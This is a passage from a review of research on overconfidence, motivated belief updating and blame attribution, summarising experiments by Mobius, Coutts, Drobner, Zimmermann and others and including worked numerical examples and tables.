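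Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), argue that self-confidence also helps people who have trouble making themselves work. Suppose a project is worth 10 to a manager if it succeeds and takes effort that costs her 4, but the effort feels as if it costs 5.5 when the time comes to start. If she has had bad news about her ability and thinks she has a 50% chance of success, her expected payoff is 5. She plans to do the project because 5 is more than 4, then puts it off because 5 is less than 5.5. Without the bad news, she would put her chances at 70%, expect a payoff of 7, and start.

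She therefore has a reason to forget bad news. She also knows that she tends to forget it, so remembering none doesn't prove much. If bad news comes half the time and she always forgets it, she should think her chances are 60%, which makes the effort worth 6, and she starts the project whether or not the news was bad. She is right about her chances on average, but she gets more done than she would with a perfect memory. The argument only works if ability makes effort more worthwhile. A student who thinks she is clever enough to pass without studying would do better with a lower opinion of herself.

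These models come closest to the motivational view in psychology, and like that view, they can explain almost any self-belief as useful or pleasant to someone. They are therefore informative only when they also specify what people lose by holding the belief and how they protect it. Kőszegi's model predicts who will turn down another test, so it can be proved wrong in a way that a general wish for self-esteem can't.

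### Why some wrong self-beliefs survive competition

A common objection to models of misspecified learning is that someone who is wrong for long enough should start to look for a better explanation. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021) studies a person who does this. The person uses one model of the world to learn and choose actions, but keeps a second in mind. After each result, she calculates how likely all the results so far are under each model. If they are more likely under the second model by a fixed factor, such as 20, she switches to it, and she may later switch back by the same rule.

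This person can consider the correct model and still reject it. Suppose the manager from the earlier example, who is certain that her ability is 1 when it is really 0, can choose only between delegating 0 and delegating −2, again with a penalty of 0.5. She delegates 0, gets an average output of 0, and concludes that the team's quality is −0.67. Delegating 0 is still the better option, so she stays with it. The correct model, in which her ability and the team's quality are both 0, also predicts an output of 0. As long as she goes on delegating 0, the evidence can't favour the correct model.

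An underconfident manager with the same kind of choice does not settle in this way. She is certain that her ability is −1, and can delegate either 0 or 2. As in the earlier example, she first delegates 0, then 2, and then lowers her estimate of the team to 0.67. That is closer to 0 than to 2, so she goes back to delegating 0. No estimate of the team lets her predict the results of both choices. The correct model predicts both exactly, and its advantage eventually exceeds any factor she could have set for switching.

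Ba proves a general form of this result in a variation on the model of Heidhues and colleagues. Overconfidence can survive against any rival model, including the correct one, while many degrees of underconfidence can't. According to Ba's earlier version, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), this is because an overconfident person's actions reinforce her mistake about the external cause, while an underconfident person's actions counteract it. People could therefore end up mostly overconfident even if they got no pleasure from overconfidence.

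A model can have a resting point and still not survive, because a manager who takes a long time to reach that point may see enough bad predictions on the way to give up her model. In Ba's general result, her model survives against every rival only if the weight she initially gives to the belief she will rest at exceeds one divided by the switching factor. With a factor of 20, the weight must be more than 5%. Once she is at the resting point, that belief predicts as well as the truth does, so a model that gives it more than 5% of the weight can never be 20 times worse than the correct model.

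Some degrees of underconfidence still survive, because there are resting points between the ranges where none exists. Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) shows that the ranges without a resting point don't shrink to nothing, however finely a person can adjust her actions. The result also depends on the switching rule. If the person judged each model only by its best-fitting version, a flexible enough rival could always seem better by fitting the noise, and she might then abandon even the correct model. Ba's rule avoids this by averaging over all the versions of a model that the person considers possible.

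Ba calls underconfidence self-correcting, which need not contradict Hestermann and Le Yaouanq. Their trapped manager predicts her success rate correctly, so her low self-belief could survive by Ba's standard too. Whether a person corrects her self-belief depends on whether her mistake makes her change what she does. Ba's underconfident manager acts on her inflated opinion of the team and gets worse results, while the trapped manager only has to stay where she is, and her results there match her expectations.

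### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what a researcher should see under each assumption when a person overrates her ability. In every column except the first, she also has some doubt about it.

| What the researcher observes | Self-belief is fixed | She overweights her successes | She starts too high but updates correctly | She enjoys or needs a high self-belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
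| Self-belief after a failure | Stays the same | Falls, but by less than an equal success would raise it | Falls as Bayes' rule requires | Falls, unless she avoids or forgets the news |
| Self-belief when she learns that the team she failed with was good | Stays the same | Should fall, but too little | Falls | Falls, unless she avoids the news |
| Self-belief over a long career | Stays the same | Rises and then falls if the bias is mild | Falls mainly when she changes setting | Stays high once she stops asking |
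| Reaction to an offer of honest feedback on her ability | Sees no use for it | Accepts it | Accepts it | Refuses it if she already thinks well of herself |
| Effect of higher stakes | Larger mistakes about the team when she can adjust her actions | None predicted | None predicted | A more realistic self-belief |
| Learning about a stranger, from the same prior and evidence | Not specified | Unbiased | The same as learning about herself | Unbiased |

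The first row is the easiest to test, and economists including Mobius and colleagues have measured self-beliefs before and after news about ability. But one result would rarely be enough, because a nearly certain self-belief moves almost as little as a fixed one. The researcher has to know how sure the person was before the news arrived, then check whether the belief moved as much as that certainty allows.

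The second row needs two unknown causes, as in the experiment by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad on blame within teams. It separates the model with a fixed self-belief from all the other models, because a person who can't doubt herself has to find a new excuse, such as bad luck, when she can no longer use her old one.

The row on feedback is the most useful for separating motives from mistakes. Someone who overweights her successes doesn't know that she does it, so she has no reason to turn down a free and accurate test. If confident people pay to avoid such a test, a wrong prior can't explain it. Their self-belief may look fixed only because they avoid information that would change it, and it could fall quickly if an employer or examiner gave them the results anyway.

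## Do people discount bad news about their own ability?

To study how people respond to bad news about themselves, economists have run experiments in which a person's own ability is the only unknown. Participants know how reliable the news is, so researchers can see whether they give it too little weight. A manager's results don't allow this test, because it is unclear how strongly they count against her and she can blame her team.

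### A test, a bet and an unreliable report

Most of these experiments resemble the one that Mobius and colleagues ran online with students at a large private university. Each student had four minutes to answer up to 30 logic questions, then estimated her chance of having scored in the top half of those who took the same version. She then received four reports, each placing her in the top or the bottom half, and gave a new estimate after each one. The reports were right 75% of the time. The researchers explained this figure by saying that each report was equally likely to come from Wise Bob, a robot that was always right, or Joke Bob, a robot that answered at random.

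The students' estimates affected their chance of winning $3. Suppose a student says her chance of being in the top half is 60%. The computer draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is above 60, she wins $3 with that percentage probability. Otherwise, she wins $3 if she really is in the top half. If she says 60% out of vanity but believes 50%, then on a draw of 55 she has what she believes is a 50% chance of winning, when an honest answer would have given her a 55% chance. Understating her estimate can also reduce her chance of winning. She therefore does best to report what she believes, whatever her attitude to risk.

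Bayes' rule gives a precise answer here. A student in the top half is three times as likely as one in the bottom half to get a good report, so a good report should multiply her odds of being in the top half by 3. A bad report should divide them by 3. To measure how far people depart from this, Mobius and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition, and fitted this equation:

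new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + G × ln 3 (if the news is good) − B × ln 3 (if the news is bad) + error.

Here δ (delta) is the weight on what the student believed before, G is the weight on good news, and B is the weight on bad news. For reports with a different accuracy *q*, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) replaces ln 3. For an unbiased person, all three weights equal 1. Conservative updating means G and B are both below 1, so her belief moves too little after either kind of news. Asymmetric updating means G is larger than B. The table shows how a student who starts at 50% updates under different weights.

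| Kind of updating | G | B | Belief after good news | Belief after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Conservative only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% | 37% |
| Asymmetric only | 1.2 | 0.8 | 79% | 29% |
| Fixed self-belief | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

### Students who gave good news more weight

The students in this experiment were both conservative and asymmetric. Mobius and colleagues estimated G at 0.37 and B at 0.30, so a student who started at 50% would move to about 60% after good news and 42% after bad news. They estimated δ at 0.92, or 0.96 after allowing for errors in the students' reports, so the students gave their earlier beliefs nearly full weight.

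These figures come from 656 of the 1,058 students who finished. The researchers left out students who ever revised their beliefs in the wrong direction, such as by becoming more confident after bad news, and those who never revised them at all. With those students included, the weights fall to 0.26 and 0.21, but their ratio hardly changes.

The simplest evidence for asymmetry comes from 224 students who, by chance, received two good reports and two bad ones. Those reports would cancel out even for someone who discounted all news equally, but these students ended up 4.8 percentage points more confident on average than they began.

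The conservatism is much larger than the asymmetry. A student who treated the 75% reports as only 60% accurate, but otherwise reasoned perfectly, would give both good and bad news a weight of 0.37. Perhaps students are used to less reliable feedback in everyday life, or did not quite believe in Wise Bob. People also update conservatively about things unrelated to themselves, as psychologists found in the 1960s when they asked participants to work out which of two urns some coloured balls came from.

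Mobius and colleagues invited some of the students back a month later to judge a robot's ability instead of their own. Each robot's starting chance of being in the top half was close to the student's own earlier estimate, and where possible the reports came in the same order. Among about 20 students who received identical reports both times, the weights on news about the robot were about 0.79 and 0.69, compared with 0.43 and 0.33 for news about themselves. This suggests that much of the students' conservatism came from caring about the answer.

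This comparison is weaker evidence that caring also causes the asymmetry. The gap between the weights on good and bad news is about 0.10 in both cases. It is smaller for the robot in proportion to the weights, but in this small group the asymmetry was not statistically significant for either the students themselves or the robot. With students who had revised their beliefs in the wrong direction or not at all included, it was statistically significant for the robot too. Students with high quiz scores were as conservative and asymmetric as those with low scores, which counts against the idea that the biases come from poor reasoning.

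Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found a different kind of asymmetry when they gave participants information about their own intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, their reactions were much less predictable and depended little on how strong the news was. In a neutral control task, whether the news was good or bad made no difference. People may therefore react too little or too much to bad news, and an average can hide this.

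Marta Kozakiewicz compared responses to real news and hypothetical news, which carries no threat. She gave two groups the same IQ test, then gave one group real signals and asked the other what they would believe if they received a given signal. Those who received real signals showed a substantial asymmetry in their responses to good and bad news. In an experiment by Exley and Kessler, people even changed their beliefs in response to signals that contained no information, but only when the signals were positive and concerned something that reflected on them.

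### Making the same test matter more

News about oneself differs from news about a robot in several ways, including how vague the person's starting belief is. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2022) kept the test the same and varied what economists call its *ego-relevance*, which is how much people care about the result because it reflects on them.

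The researchers gave 419 participants 15 visual puzzles and asked them to estimate their chance of scoring in the top half of their session. Half of the participants then read an article about how well IQ tests predict income and health, and the other half read one arguing that IQ tests do not measure intelligence properly. Everyone then received two reports, each with a two-thirds chance of being right. The researchers assigned the articles at random after the first estimate, so any difference between the groups in scores or first estimates was due to chance.

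Participants who had read that the test mattered ended up 4.8 points more confident than the others. They also gave good news more weight than bad news, while the others weighted the two equally. Some of the difference came from people who revised their beliefs in the opposite direction from the news. Participants who thought the test mattered made this mistake more often after bad news than after good, while the others made it equally often after both. Researchers commonly exclude people who make this mistake, which may remove some of the bias they are trying to measure.

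This is the best evidence that a motive causes the asymmetry, though the articles could also have given participants information. A student who does well at university and reads that IQ tests predict success might sensibly conclude that she did well on the test. Because she had already given her starting estimate, this change in her belief would appear in the regression as extra weight on good news and too little on bad. The effect is probably small, since she was competing with 20 to 30 people from the same pool of laboratory participants, most of whom could have reasoned the same way.

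### Experiments that found no such bias

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared participants' beliefs about events that reflected on them, events that affected only their earnings, and events that they had no reason to care about. Participants updated conservatively and asymmetrically about all three, to much the same degree. If the asymmetry is just as large for events that don't matter to people, self-protection can't be the cause. Coutts attributed the asymmetry partly to confirmation bias, which made the order of signals matter, and the conservatism to participants who did not change their answers. Despite these errors, participants' final beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule required.

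Coutts's participants also gave bad news more weight than good news, according to *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* (Drobner, 2025), a dissertation that reviews these experiments. Seda Ertac reported in 2011 that people overweighted bad news about their own performance, except those who were very confident to begin with.

Money alone does not seem to make people favour good news either. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, showed participants two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, and the other with the colours reversed. He told them the chance that each urn was in use, then drew balls one at a time from the urn in use. Some participants would earn a larger bonus if it was one particular urn, so a ball of that urn's more common colour was good news. On average, they stayed close to Bayes' rule and treated good and bad news alike. Individuals varied a lot,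 but Barron found no sizeable group who consistently favoured good news.

Barron's result narrows the explanation without contradicting the experiments on IQ. People may want to be clever but not care in the same way about the color of an urn. Barron's signals were also weaker, with 62.5% accuracy compared with 75% for the reports the students received. Massey and Wu found in 2005 that people give too little weight to strong signals and too much to weak ones, which could help explain why Barron's participants were less conservative than the students.

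Results also depend on whether researchers ask people about their score or their rank. Grossman and Owens found no bias when people updated their beliefs about their own scores, but the experiment was small, with 78 people in its working-paper version. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud (2023) repeated and generalised it in *No evidence of biased updating in beliefs about absolute performance*, and also found no evidence of bias. People may care less about getting 11 answers right than about beating half the group. They also know more about their own answers than about other people's, which leaves less room for wishful thinking.

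Drobner lists nine economic experiments on beliefs about oneself. Two found that people gave more weight to good news, two found that they gave more weight to bad news, and five found no difference. This tally counts every experiment equally, however many people took part, and "no difference" may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect one, such as a gap between weights of 0.37 and 0.30. The tally shows that asymmetric updating is not a dependable feature of how people learn about themselves, but it can't show how large the average effect is. Measuring that would require combining the experiments' estimates, weighted by their precision.

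Psychologists and neuroscientists have found more consistent results with a different task. Participants estimate their chance of an event such as getting a particular disease, hear how common it is among similar people, and then estimate again. In 14 of the 15 studies on Drobner's list, people revised their estimates more when the figure was better than they had expected than when it was worse. One of these studies found no such effect among people with depression. But these experiments concern people's future, not their ability, and there is no exact right answer to compare the estimates with. A woman who exercises daily may have good reason to think that the average risk of heart disease overstates her own.

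### When the truth is about to come out

Drobner noticed that the psychology and economics experiments differ in whether participants can expect to learn the truth. Participants in a psychology experiment can't find out during the session whether they will get a disease, but an economist who has marked their IQ tests knows how they ranked and could tell them. Among the economics experiments, only Coutts explicitly told participants that they would learn the truth by the end, and his participants gave bad news more weight than good news.

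People who expect to learn the truth soon have little time to enjoy a flattering belief and may prefer to prepare for disappointment. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution*, tested this with 200 people who took an intelligence test and estimated their rank in a group of four. Some knew they would learn their true rank during the experiment, and others knew they would not. Those who would not learn their rank gave good news more weight than bad, while those who would learn it treated both more evenly. He assigned conditions by session, and there were only ten sessions, so one unusual session could have affected the result more than the number of participants suggests.

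More recently, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, tested a case between these extremes by telling participants their true rank four weeks after the first session. Participants gave unfavourable reports less weight than favourable ones, so a month's delay seems long enough for the bias to appear. Managers usually wait longer than that for clear evidence of their ability, and some never get it. If this explanation is right, laboratory experiments that reveal the truth at the end will understate how much people favour good news in ordinary life.

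Timing can't be the whole explanation. Drobner and Goerg told all their participants that they would never learn the truth, yet those who thought the test was unimportant showed no asymmetry. People apparently have to care about the answer as well as expect not to learn it soon. Timing also doesn't explain why Coutts found the same pattern for events his participants had no reason to care about.

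### How plainly the news is put

People may also find it easier to discount bad news if nobody states it outright. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022), in *Protecting the ego*, give the example of a student choosing between two supervisors. Both praise good work, but one also says clearly when work is poor, while the other stays silent. A student who understands this can infer from silence that her work is poor, but she can avoid that conclusion more easily than if she were told.

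In their experiment, some participants who did badly on an IQ test saw a red sign with the words "You are in the bottom half". Others saw a grey sign with only three dots, though they knew what it meant. Participants discounted the grey sign but not the red one. When the signs concerned a random number instead of their IQ rank, they treated good and bad news alike with either sign, so the grey sign wasn't simply harder to understand.

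Many participants chose the vaguer feedback. Those learning about their IQ rank were 26 percentage points more likely to choose feedback that played down bad news than those learning about a random number. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to choose less accurate feedback, even though they earned money for accurate beliefs. On average, people who chose the vaguer and less accurate feedback were still overconfident at the end, but those who received explicit bad news were not.

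Wording can't account for every result either, since Mobius and colleagues found asymmetry with reports that plainly placed students in the top or bottom half. They also measured whether students wanted to know the truth, by offering them the chance to learn for certain whether they were in the top half. On average, students valued this information at about 17 cents, but 9% would give up money not to know.

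The less confident students were more likely to avoid learning the truth about their ability. This goes against Kőszegi's model, in which people enjoy thinking well of themselves and those who already do turn down further tests. Eil and Rao similarly found that people who had received bad news were averse to further information. People who have had several bad reports may want to keep what hope they have left, whereas those who have done well expect the truth to be pleasant.

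### What remains after a few weeks

Most of these experiments last about an hour, which is too short to see how beliefs change as people forget. Zimmermann (2020) measured beliefs both soon after feedback and later in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*. Bad feedback lowered people's self-beliefs at first, but this effect faded, while the effect of good feedback lasted. People were also worse at recalling the bad feedback. Measuring beliefs only on the first day would have suggested that people learned from both kinds of feedback.

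People became less biased when Zimmermann gave them an incentive to be accurate. This fits models in which a high self-belief is pleasant to hold but harmful to act on, and it suggests that people had not entirely forgotten the bad news. Cordes and colleagues also found self-serving memory among participants who felt that the task reflected on them.

Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021), in *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior*, gave people feedback on tests of verbal skills and maths, then brought them back a week later. Men had been more optimistic than women about their performance, especially in maths. The feedback changed people's beliefs, but much of the gap remained after a week, particularly among those who had received bad news. Coffman and colleagues concluded that their results were "not well-explained by motivated reasoning". A week may be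 too short for bad news to fade, or people's beliefs may drift back towards what they had expected of themselves, whether or not that was flattering. The second possibility resembles the idea that people want to confirm their existing self-views, and it would keep underconfident people underconfident.

### Slow revision compared with none

None of these experiments found that people gave news zero weight, as they would if their self-beliefs were fixed. The students in the largest experiment gave bad news less than a third of the weight they should have, but they clearly lowered their estimates.

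An average could hide a group of people who never change their minds. About 16% of the students who completed the experiment gave the same estimate throughout, but some of them were probably just not paying attention. In the follow-up, 10% never changed their estimate of the robot, even though they had no pride at stake. The share of people with fixed self-beliefs is therefore likely to be much smaller than 16%.

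Slow revision can still leave people wrong for a long time. The table considers a student in the bottom half who starts out 80% sure that she is in the top half. It shows roughly how many reports of a given accuracy she needs, on average, to become 80% sure that she is in the bottom half. It compares an unbiased student with one who has the experiment's weights of 0.37 and 0.30 and gives her earlier beliefs full weight.

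| Accuracy of each report | Reports needed: unbiased student | Reports needed: student with the measured weights |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 19 |
| 65% | 15 | 67 |
| 60% | 34 | 206 |
| 55% | 138 | Never |

At 75% accuracy, three reports in four are bad, which is more than enough to overcome the extra weight she gives to the good ones. At 55%, she gets nearly as many good reports as bad, and her slight preference for good news is enough to cancel out what she should learn. In general, she stops learning when the ratio of G to B reaches the ratio of accurate to inaccurate reports. The measured ratio is about 1.2, far below the 3 she would need to stay overconfident with the reports in the experiment.

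This calculation assumes that people have the same biases about weaker news, which Massey and Wu's results give some reason to doubt. With that caveat, a fixed self-belief is a poor description of someone who gets frequent, clear feedback. It may be a tolerable approximation for someone whose feedback is rare or barely informative, although even the student in the last row would change her mind if she started getting better reports, unlike someone with a fixed self-belief.

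The experiments also measure a narrow kind of self-belief. Like the participants who judged suicide notes, the students had no settled opinion of their skill at the task. Mobius and colleagues found no clear sign that students who started out more confident responded more asymmetrically to good and bad news, but people may defend a belief more firmly if they have held it for years.

People can also accept bad news about a test without accepting what it implies about them. In Drobner and Goerg's experiment, participants who happened to receive more bad reports about their rank later rated the test as less important to their success in study and work, and said they had tried less hard on it. This response came mostly from a minority who had given bad news more weight than good when judging their rank. An experimenter who asked them only about their rank would conclude that they were, if anything,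 too hard on themselves, and would miss how they protected their broader opinion of their own ability.

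## Who or what gets the blame when two causes are unknown?

The experiments on good and bad news leave out the possibility that the manager's team may be to blame for a poor result. She doesn't know how good she or her team is. In the standard economic example, an overconfident manager in this position blames her team. Coutts and colleagues put students in a similar position. The students judged themselves too favorably, as one might expect, but they also judged their teammates too favorably.

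### Two ways to protect a self-belief

When a person's own ability is the only unknown, she can protect her self-belief only by giving bad news too little weight. If a second cause is unknown too, she can also accept the news and blame that cause. Coutts and colleagues study this extra freedom in a theoretical model.

Suppose a student and her teammate have each taken a quiz, and she thinks each has a 50% chance of having scored in the top half. She then gets reports on the pair. Each report is good 90% of the time if both scored in the top half, 50% of the time if only one did, and 10% of the time if neither did. After one bad report, Bayes' rule lowers both chances to 30%. The table compares her with two students who protect their self-beliefs.

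| After one bad report | Her own chance of being in the top half | Her teammate's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 30% | 30% |
| Blames her teammate | 38% | 22% |
| Gives bad reports half weight | 38% | 38% |

The student who blames her teammate gives the bad report full weight. The two chances still fall by a total of 40 points, but 28 of those points come off the teammate's chance and 12 off her own. The student who gives bad reports half weight blames both herself and her teammate less. A researcher who asked the two students only about themselves would see no difference between them.

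The difference matters once students can change partners. A new partner picked at random has a 50% chance of being in the top half. After two good reports and three bad ones, an unbiased student thinks her teammate's chance is 45%, so she should swap. A student who gives bad reports half weight puts it at 54% and keeps her teammate. One who blames her teammate would be even more eager to swap than the unbiased student.

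### Too kind to the partner as well

Coutts and colleagues ran their experiment with 426 students, according to *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), a University of Portsmouth press release. The students took a computerised quiz. The researchers then paired each of them with either another student who had taken the same quiz or what the press release calls a virtual robot, and told them how the team had done. The students estimated their own performance and their partner's. In the last part, they could swap their partner for a randomly chosen one before estimating again.

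Students with a human partner gave good feedback more weight than bad when judging both themselves and their partner, although they could have protected their self-beliefs by blaming the partner. They ended up more confident in their own performance, and they hesitated to swap partners even when a new one might have been better. Leonie Gerhards, one of the researchers, describes overconfident employees as "too content with their teammates".

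The models predict the reverse. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, the manager takes work away from a team that deserves to keep it, and Hestermann and Le Yaouanq expect overconfident people to be too easily dissatisfied with their environment. The researchers seem to have noticed the gap early. In *No one to blame*, an earlier version of the paper, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2018) tested for two kinds of self-attribution bias and rejected both. Students gave bad news too little weight but did not attribute it to either member of the team.

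The two patterns differ in how easily people could notice their mistake. If an overconfident manager underrates her team, her errors can cancel, but if she overrates both herself and the team by 1, she expects a result 2 too high every time. The students' errors also added up, so they could keep their beliefs only by giving bad feedback too little weight. A laboratory session is too short to show whether anyone could keep doing this through a year of bad results.

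Alexander Coutts suggests that someone who wants to be the key player on a project could take on all the work, but would then risk finding out that she isn't the expert she thought. Raising her opinion of her partner is easier. Zahra Murad similarly suggests that people overrate colleagues to justify handing tasks to them. Both ideas fit office life, but wanting the team to have done well may be enough to explain the bias. Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021), in *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes*, found that people's beliefs about outcomes such as economic growth and company profits are self-serving too. A student who wants her team to have done well has a reason to discount bad news about the whole team, which would leave her with a higher opinion of both members.

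Students' reluctance to swap partners is weaker evidence than their estimates, because people often stay with what they have. But a general dislike of change would not make students overrate their partners.

People can be generous to others even when no shared result is at stake. Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, had online players steer a token through a maze that kept rotating. Every second round, the players said whether the result was due to ability, the maze, the rotations or luck. They credited ability for wins more than they blamed it for losses. A week later they watched what they believed were another player's games, which were their own with the mazes flipped left to right. The gap between wins and losses was about twice as large when they judged the supposed stranger (d = 1.07, against 0.54 for themselves), which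 self-protection can't explain. The comparison isn't perfect, because watching a game differs from playing one and everyone played before they watched.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2022) studied how people judge decision makers whose results depend on both luck and choices that nobody else sees. People attributed good results to luck more than they did bad ones, so the decision makers got too little credit.

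### A random number in the partner's place

Coutts and colleagues also ran a version in which a random number replaced the teammate. The students still cared about their own quiz performance, and their feedback still combined it with something unknown. This time they gave good and bad feedback similar weight when judging both themselves and the number, and their beliefs about their own performance were more accurate.

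The bias was weaker when the other unknown cause was a random number than when it was a teammate. If people blamed outside causes whenever they could and wanted to, the bias should have been at least as strong with the random number, which has no feelings and can be blamed without consequence. The extra freedom in the theoretical model makes bias possible, but people evidently don't always use it.

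The researchers' explanation concerns human action. In a separate validation experiment, participants distorted their beliefs more when people's actions produced the results. Being judged alongside another person may make the feedback feel more like a verdict, although this finding alone doesn't show why.

Another possibility is that people have more precise expectations about a randomly drawn number than about a person. Someone who has heard how a computer draws a number can work out how surprising the team's result was. She has no such figures for a stranger's quiz score, so she can adjust what she thinks she expected of him. Her vaguer expectations would then leave more room for bias with human partners, whether or not she cares about them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving students exact odds for a human partner, or very vague ones for a number.

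Students in the random-number version judged their own ability, unlike those who judged a robot for Mobius and colleagues, but they still did so without bias. This is a problem for both the idea that people always discount bad news about themselves and the idea that they always blame something else.

### Blaming chance in a game of skill

People do blame chance in other settings. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) designed a touchscreen version of whack-a-mole in which each mole appeared for less than a second. In the "skill" state, players got good feedback if they hit close enough to the mole's centre. In the "random" state, good and bad feedback were equally likely wherever they hit. The game switched states about every 29 hits without warning. After each hit, players said which state they thought they were in and how confident they were.

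The researchers set each player's target zone so that about half of her hits would fall inside it. Good feedback was therefore almost as common in the random state (50%) as in the skill state (56%), so a bad result alone was very weak evidence about the state. A player who thought the two states equally likely and ignored where she had hit should have lowered her probability of the skill state from 50% to about 47% after bad feedback, or raised it to 53% after good. She could learn much more only by comparing the feedback with where she had hit.

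Players chose "skill" much more often after good feedback than after bad, treating good results as earned and bad ones as chance. They were more accurate in the skill state than in the random state after good feedback, and more accurate in the random state after bad feedback.

To find out why, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model to each player's answers. The model assumes that a player has her own idea of how large the target zone is. She counts bad feedback on a hit inside that zone, or good feedback on a hit outside it, as evidence that the game is random. The evidence builds up from hit to hit, though older evidence fades. The model also lets her treat good and bad feedback differently.

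On average, players imagined a zone almost twice as large as the real one. Suppose the real zone reaches 10 millimetres from the centre and a player thinks it reaches 19. In the skill state, she hits 15 millimetres away and gets bad feedback. She thought the hit was good, so she concludes that the game has turned random. If the same hit had brought good feedback by luck in the random state, she would have noticed nothing odd. Most of her hits look good to her, so she finds nearly all bad feedback surprising and nearly all good feedback natural.

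The researchers tested each part of the model by removing it and comparing the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The full model scored 464. Forcing the imagined zone to match the real one raised the score to 526, whereas removing either of the two differences between good and bad feedback raised it only to 483 or 502. Players also tended to credit skill after good feedback regardless of their aim, but their inflated view of their aim mattered more.

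This fits the expectations explanation that Miller and Ross favoured, although the task doesn't show why players expected to hit so well.

The imagined zone could also be a mistake about the game rather than about oneself. A player might know exactly where her finger landed but think the rules are more lenient than they are. Okamoto and colleagues consider this less likely, because players had 80 practice hits after which they learned the true state. They also asked players to predict their scores in an earlier session. Players who overestimated their accuracy were less accurate, and the best players slightly underestimated theirs. People with only a rough sense of where they hit would make the same errors, much like Moore and Healy's quiz-takers.

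The payment rule was another weakness. The researchers told players they would earn a point each time they named the state correctly and got good feedback, so after bad feedback players had nothing to gain from thinking carefully. The study also left out 15 of its 66 participants, mostly because they did no better than guessing or gave the same answer nearly every time.

After bad feedback, players were more confident in their answers when the game was random than when it depended on skill. After good feedback, their confidence was no different between random and skill-based games. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the bias makes people overconfident when they blame outside causes, but not when they take credit for success.

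Blaming chance in this way can also sustain itself. A player who had just said "random" was less likely to change her mind after bad feedback than after good. As long as she thinks the feedback is random, she has no reason to learn about her aim from it.

### From excuses to self-beliefs

Okamoto and colleagues inferred what players thought of their aim, but Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, asked students directly. The 64 students estimated things like the height of houses and the weight of animals, and before each question they said how well they expected to do compared with other people. They then received a made-up score, such as having beaten 45% of a reference group. The researchers set each score by adding a planned surprise to the student's recent expectations.

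In half the rounds, the students knew the computer might have altered their score. One of the researchers explains in a post about the study, *When success doesn't stick*, that a cartoon angel robot could improve a score and a devil robot could worsen it. After each of these rounds, the students said whether they thought the computer had interfered.

Students blamed the computer for worse-than-expected scores about five percentage points more often than for better-than-expected ones. When they suspected interference, they revised their expectations about half as much as when they didn't. Most of this discounting is sensible, because a score that may be false deserves less weight. Only the difference between how they treated good and bad scores is self-serving.

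But the students also learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. After a disappointing score, the typical student moved her expectation 24% of the way toward the score, and after a pleasing one, 11%. Suppose she expects to beat 50% of people and hears that she beat only 30%. She lowers her expectation by 4.8 points if she believes the score and by about 2.4 if she blames the computer. If she hears that she beat 70%, she raises it by 2.2 points if she believes the score and by about 1.1 if she attributes it to the computer.

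Her excuses barely change this balance. If she blames the computer for 50% of bad scores and credits it with 45% of good ones, a bad score lowers her self-estimate by about 3.6 points on average and a good one raises it by about 1.7. The figures would be almost the same if she suspected the computer equally often in both cases. So a person can make self-serving excuses and still become harder on herself.

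Zamfir and Dayan's players showed the same combination. They revised their estimates of their skill more after results they put down to ability, and they learned more from losses than from wins when judging themselves, though not when judging the supposed stranger. These results conflict with experiments in which people gave good news about their intelligence more weight. If people care less about guessing animals' weights than about their intelligence, that would explain equal learning from wins and losses, but not more learning from losses.

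In Mayer and colleagues' study, students with higher self-esteem had a stronger tendency to blame the computer for bad scores, and those with lower self-esteem showed a larger bias toward learning from bad scores over good ones. Students with more depressive symptoms also learned in a more negative way. They blamed the computer less overall, but the difference in blame between good and bad scores did not vary reliably with their symptoms. The post describes people with low self-esteem and people with depressive symptoms as alike in how they interpret good feedback, which blurs this distinction. The participants were 64 students filling in a questionnaire, not patients, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

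Zamfir and Dayan found that players who thought themselves more skilled took more credit for wins and less blame for losses, and that these explanations then affected what they thought of their skill. In a simulation, they gave 100 artificial players the same starting belief and the same series of wins and losses. The players' explanations varied slightly by chance, and their beliefs about their skill drifted further and further apart. Two people with the same ability, motives, starting point and record could therefore end up with different beliefs about themselves.

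### How freely beliefs about the outside world move

These experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Okamoto and colleagues compared players' answers with the truth, so a player who began with an inflated view of her aim counted as biased. Coutts and colleagues studied how students' beliefs responded to feedback. A student can begin with an inflated self-belief and still give good and bad news equal weight. The same person could therefore blame chance in the mole game and show no bias with the random number.

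Luck also differs from other outside causes, because a manager who blames it thinks no worse of her team. Evidence that people blame luck therefore suggests that they protect themselves, but not that they readily revise their beliefs about outside causes, as models of misguided learning require.

Those models require people to resist bad news about themselves but not about the external cause. Neither version of Coutts and colleagues' experiment produced that combination. Participants resisted bad news about both themselves and the other cause when that cause was a human partner, and about neither when it was a random number.

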